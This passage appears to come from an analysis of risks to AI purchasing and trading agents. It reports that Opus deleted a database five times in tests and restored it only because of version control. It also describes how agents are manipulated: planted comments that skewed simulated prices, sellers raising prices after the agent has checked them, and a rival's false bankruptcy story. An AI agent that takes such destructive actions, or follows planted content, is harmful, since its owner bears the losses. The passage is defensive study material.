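
A market maker can accept frequent small losses because the spread pays for them. But if an agent saves its owner $20 on each of 500 purchases a year and then deletes a database that costs $1 million to replace, the savings would take 100 years to cover the loss. In Rapoport's tests, Opus restored the database after each of its five mistakes, but only because the file was under version control, which keeps old copies. For destructive actions like this, backups and limits on what the agent can access matter more than a good average record.

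Many beliefs also lack a reference price. Price limits and market halts compare an agent's situation with an external number, but no data feed reports whether a supplier will stay in business or a contractor is honest. An "only if unchanged" condition can cover more cases than a price limit because it needs only a version number or a hash, though the underlying record must still change when the fact does. Explicit end dates work well for official rules, but few documents have them.

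### When the attacker causes the change

When news arrives at random, as in the sniping model, a shorter exposure window always helps because news is less likely to arrive during it. But an attacker who controls the fact can wait until the agent has checked it and then change it, so a shorter window may not help.

Suppose a shop needs one second to raise a price after an agent reads it. If the agent takes ten minutes to buy, the shop can raise the price first every time. Cutting that delay to five minutes would halve the risk from rare random price changes but would not stop this shop. The agent has to buy in less than one second or make the purchase conditional on the price.

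When a counterparty controls a fact, an agent should choose its checks by how much harm a change would do, rather than by how often the fact has changed before. The owner of a cancellation page that hasn't changed for a year can still change it on the day an agent arrives.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Market makers use different software and data, so when one firm makes a mistake, another can often profit from it. Thousands of AI agents, however, may be copies of the same model, with the same knowledge cutoff and the same blind spots.

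Using several different models may help less than one would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each order that the gap between the price and the share's true value could explain, and compared what was left. If these leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

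(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight such models would leave a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. The sample is small, and its most capable model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

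Ross and colleagues also simulated a market. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. When every agent read eight comments that called the official valuation 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. The agents may partly have been obeying instructions rather than sharing a judgement, because the comments also told them to use the lower value. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

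Mixing models helps only when they respond differently to the event. The FARSIGHT simulation tested its three models in equal shares. In the headline runs, 200 mixed agents crashed the market 92 percent of the time, because all three models tended to sell on the headline. In the crash started by other traders, 400 mixed agents deepened the fall to 12.8 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for DeepSeek alone, because Luna doesn't sell just because the price is falling.

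Shared mistakes also make an attack cheaper per victim. If finding a mistake costs an attacker C and exploiting it earns g per agent, the attack is profitable once more than C/g agents make that mistake. If C is $10,000 and g is $5, the attacker needs more than 2,000 agents. But a developer who learns of the mistake may be able to correct it in all of them at once.

### Buying a ticket with a $600 limit

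Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight for at most $600, and the agent finds one for $500. The table shows a possible series of checks. The times are rough assumptions because neither AP2 nor UCP publishes times for its checks.

| Check | Added time | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up entry rules on official pages | 30 seconds | Someone promotes an outdated rule in search results | None likely, but the official page may be late |
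| Compare fares from three permitted sellers | 20 seconds | One seller overcharges | All three raise prices for AI agents |
| Read the chosen fare again and refuse a rise of more than 3 percent | 2 seconds | The seller raises the fare from $500 to $599 | The seller raises it to $515 |
| Approve only the exact order the seller has signed | Under 1 second | The seller changes the price or flight after approval | The order contains bad terms from the start |
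| Payment mandate: at most $600, three sellers, one-hour expiry | Under 1 second | A fake shop takes the payment, or a real one charges $700 | A permitted seller charges $599 |
| Stop after three failed attempts and ask the traveller | None, unless it happens | A page keeps changing to trap the agent in a loop | A seller wants the booking to fail |

The agent can reduce the price movement it is exposed to by doing the slow checks first. If it compared fares and then spent 30 seconds on entry rules, the fares would be at least 30 seconds old when it paid. Reading the chosen fare last makes it about 2 seconds old, which cuts the typical price move to about a quarter under the square-root rule.

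With the $600 limit alone, a seller could add up to $100 to the $500 fare. The 3 percent rule reduces that to $15, but it will sometimes make the agent refuse a genuine increase. If that happens in one booking out of 50 and the agent then spends another 22 seconds comparing fares, the average delay is less than half a second per booking. A fare that really has gone up will need a new decision, which is safer than an automatic purchase under the old limit.

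None of these checks would stop a rival airline from planting a false story that the $500 airline is about to go bankrupt. Suppose the rival charges $580, and a bankruptcy would leave the traveller with a worthless ticket and force them to buy the $580 one as well. If p is the probability of bankruptcy, the expected cost of staying with the cheaper airline is $500 + $580 × p, so the agent should switch once p exceeds 80/580, or about 14 percent. The rival can therefore win the sale without convincing the agent that the story is true, and the sale would pass every check on the price, the seller and the order.
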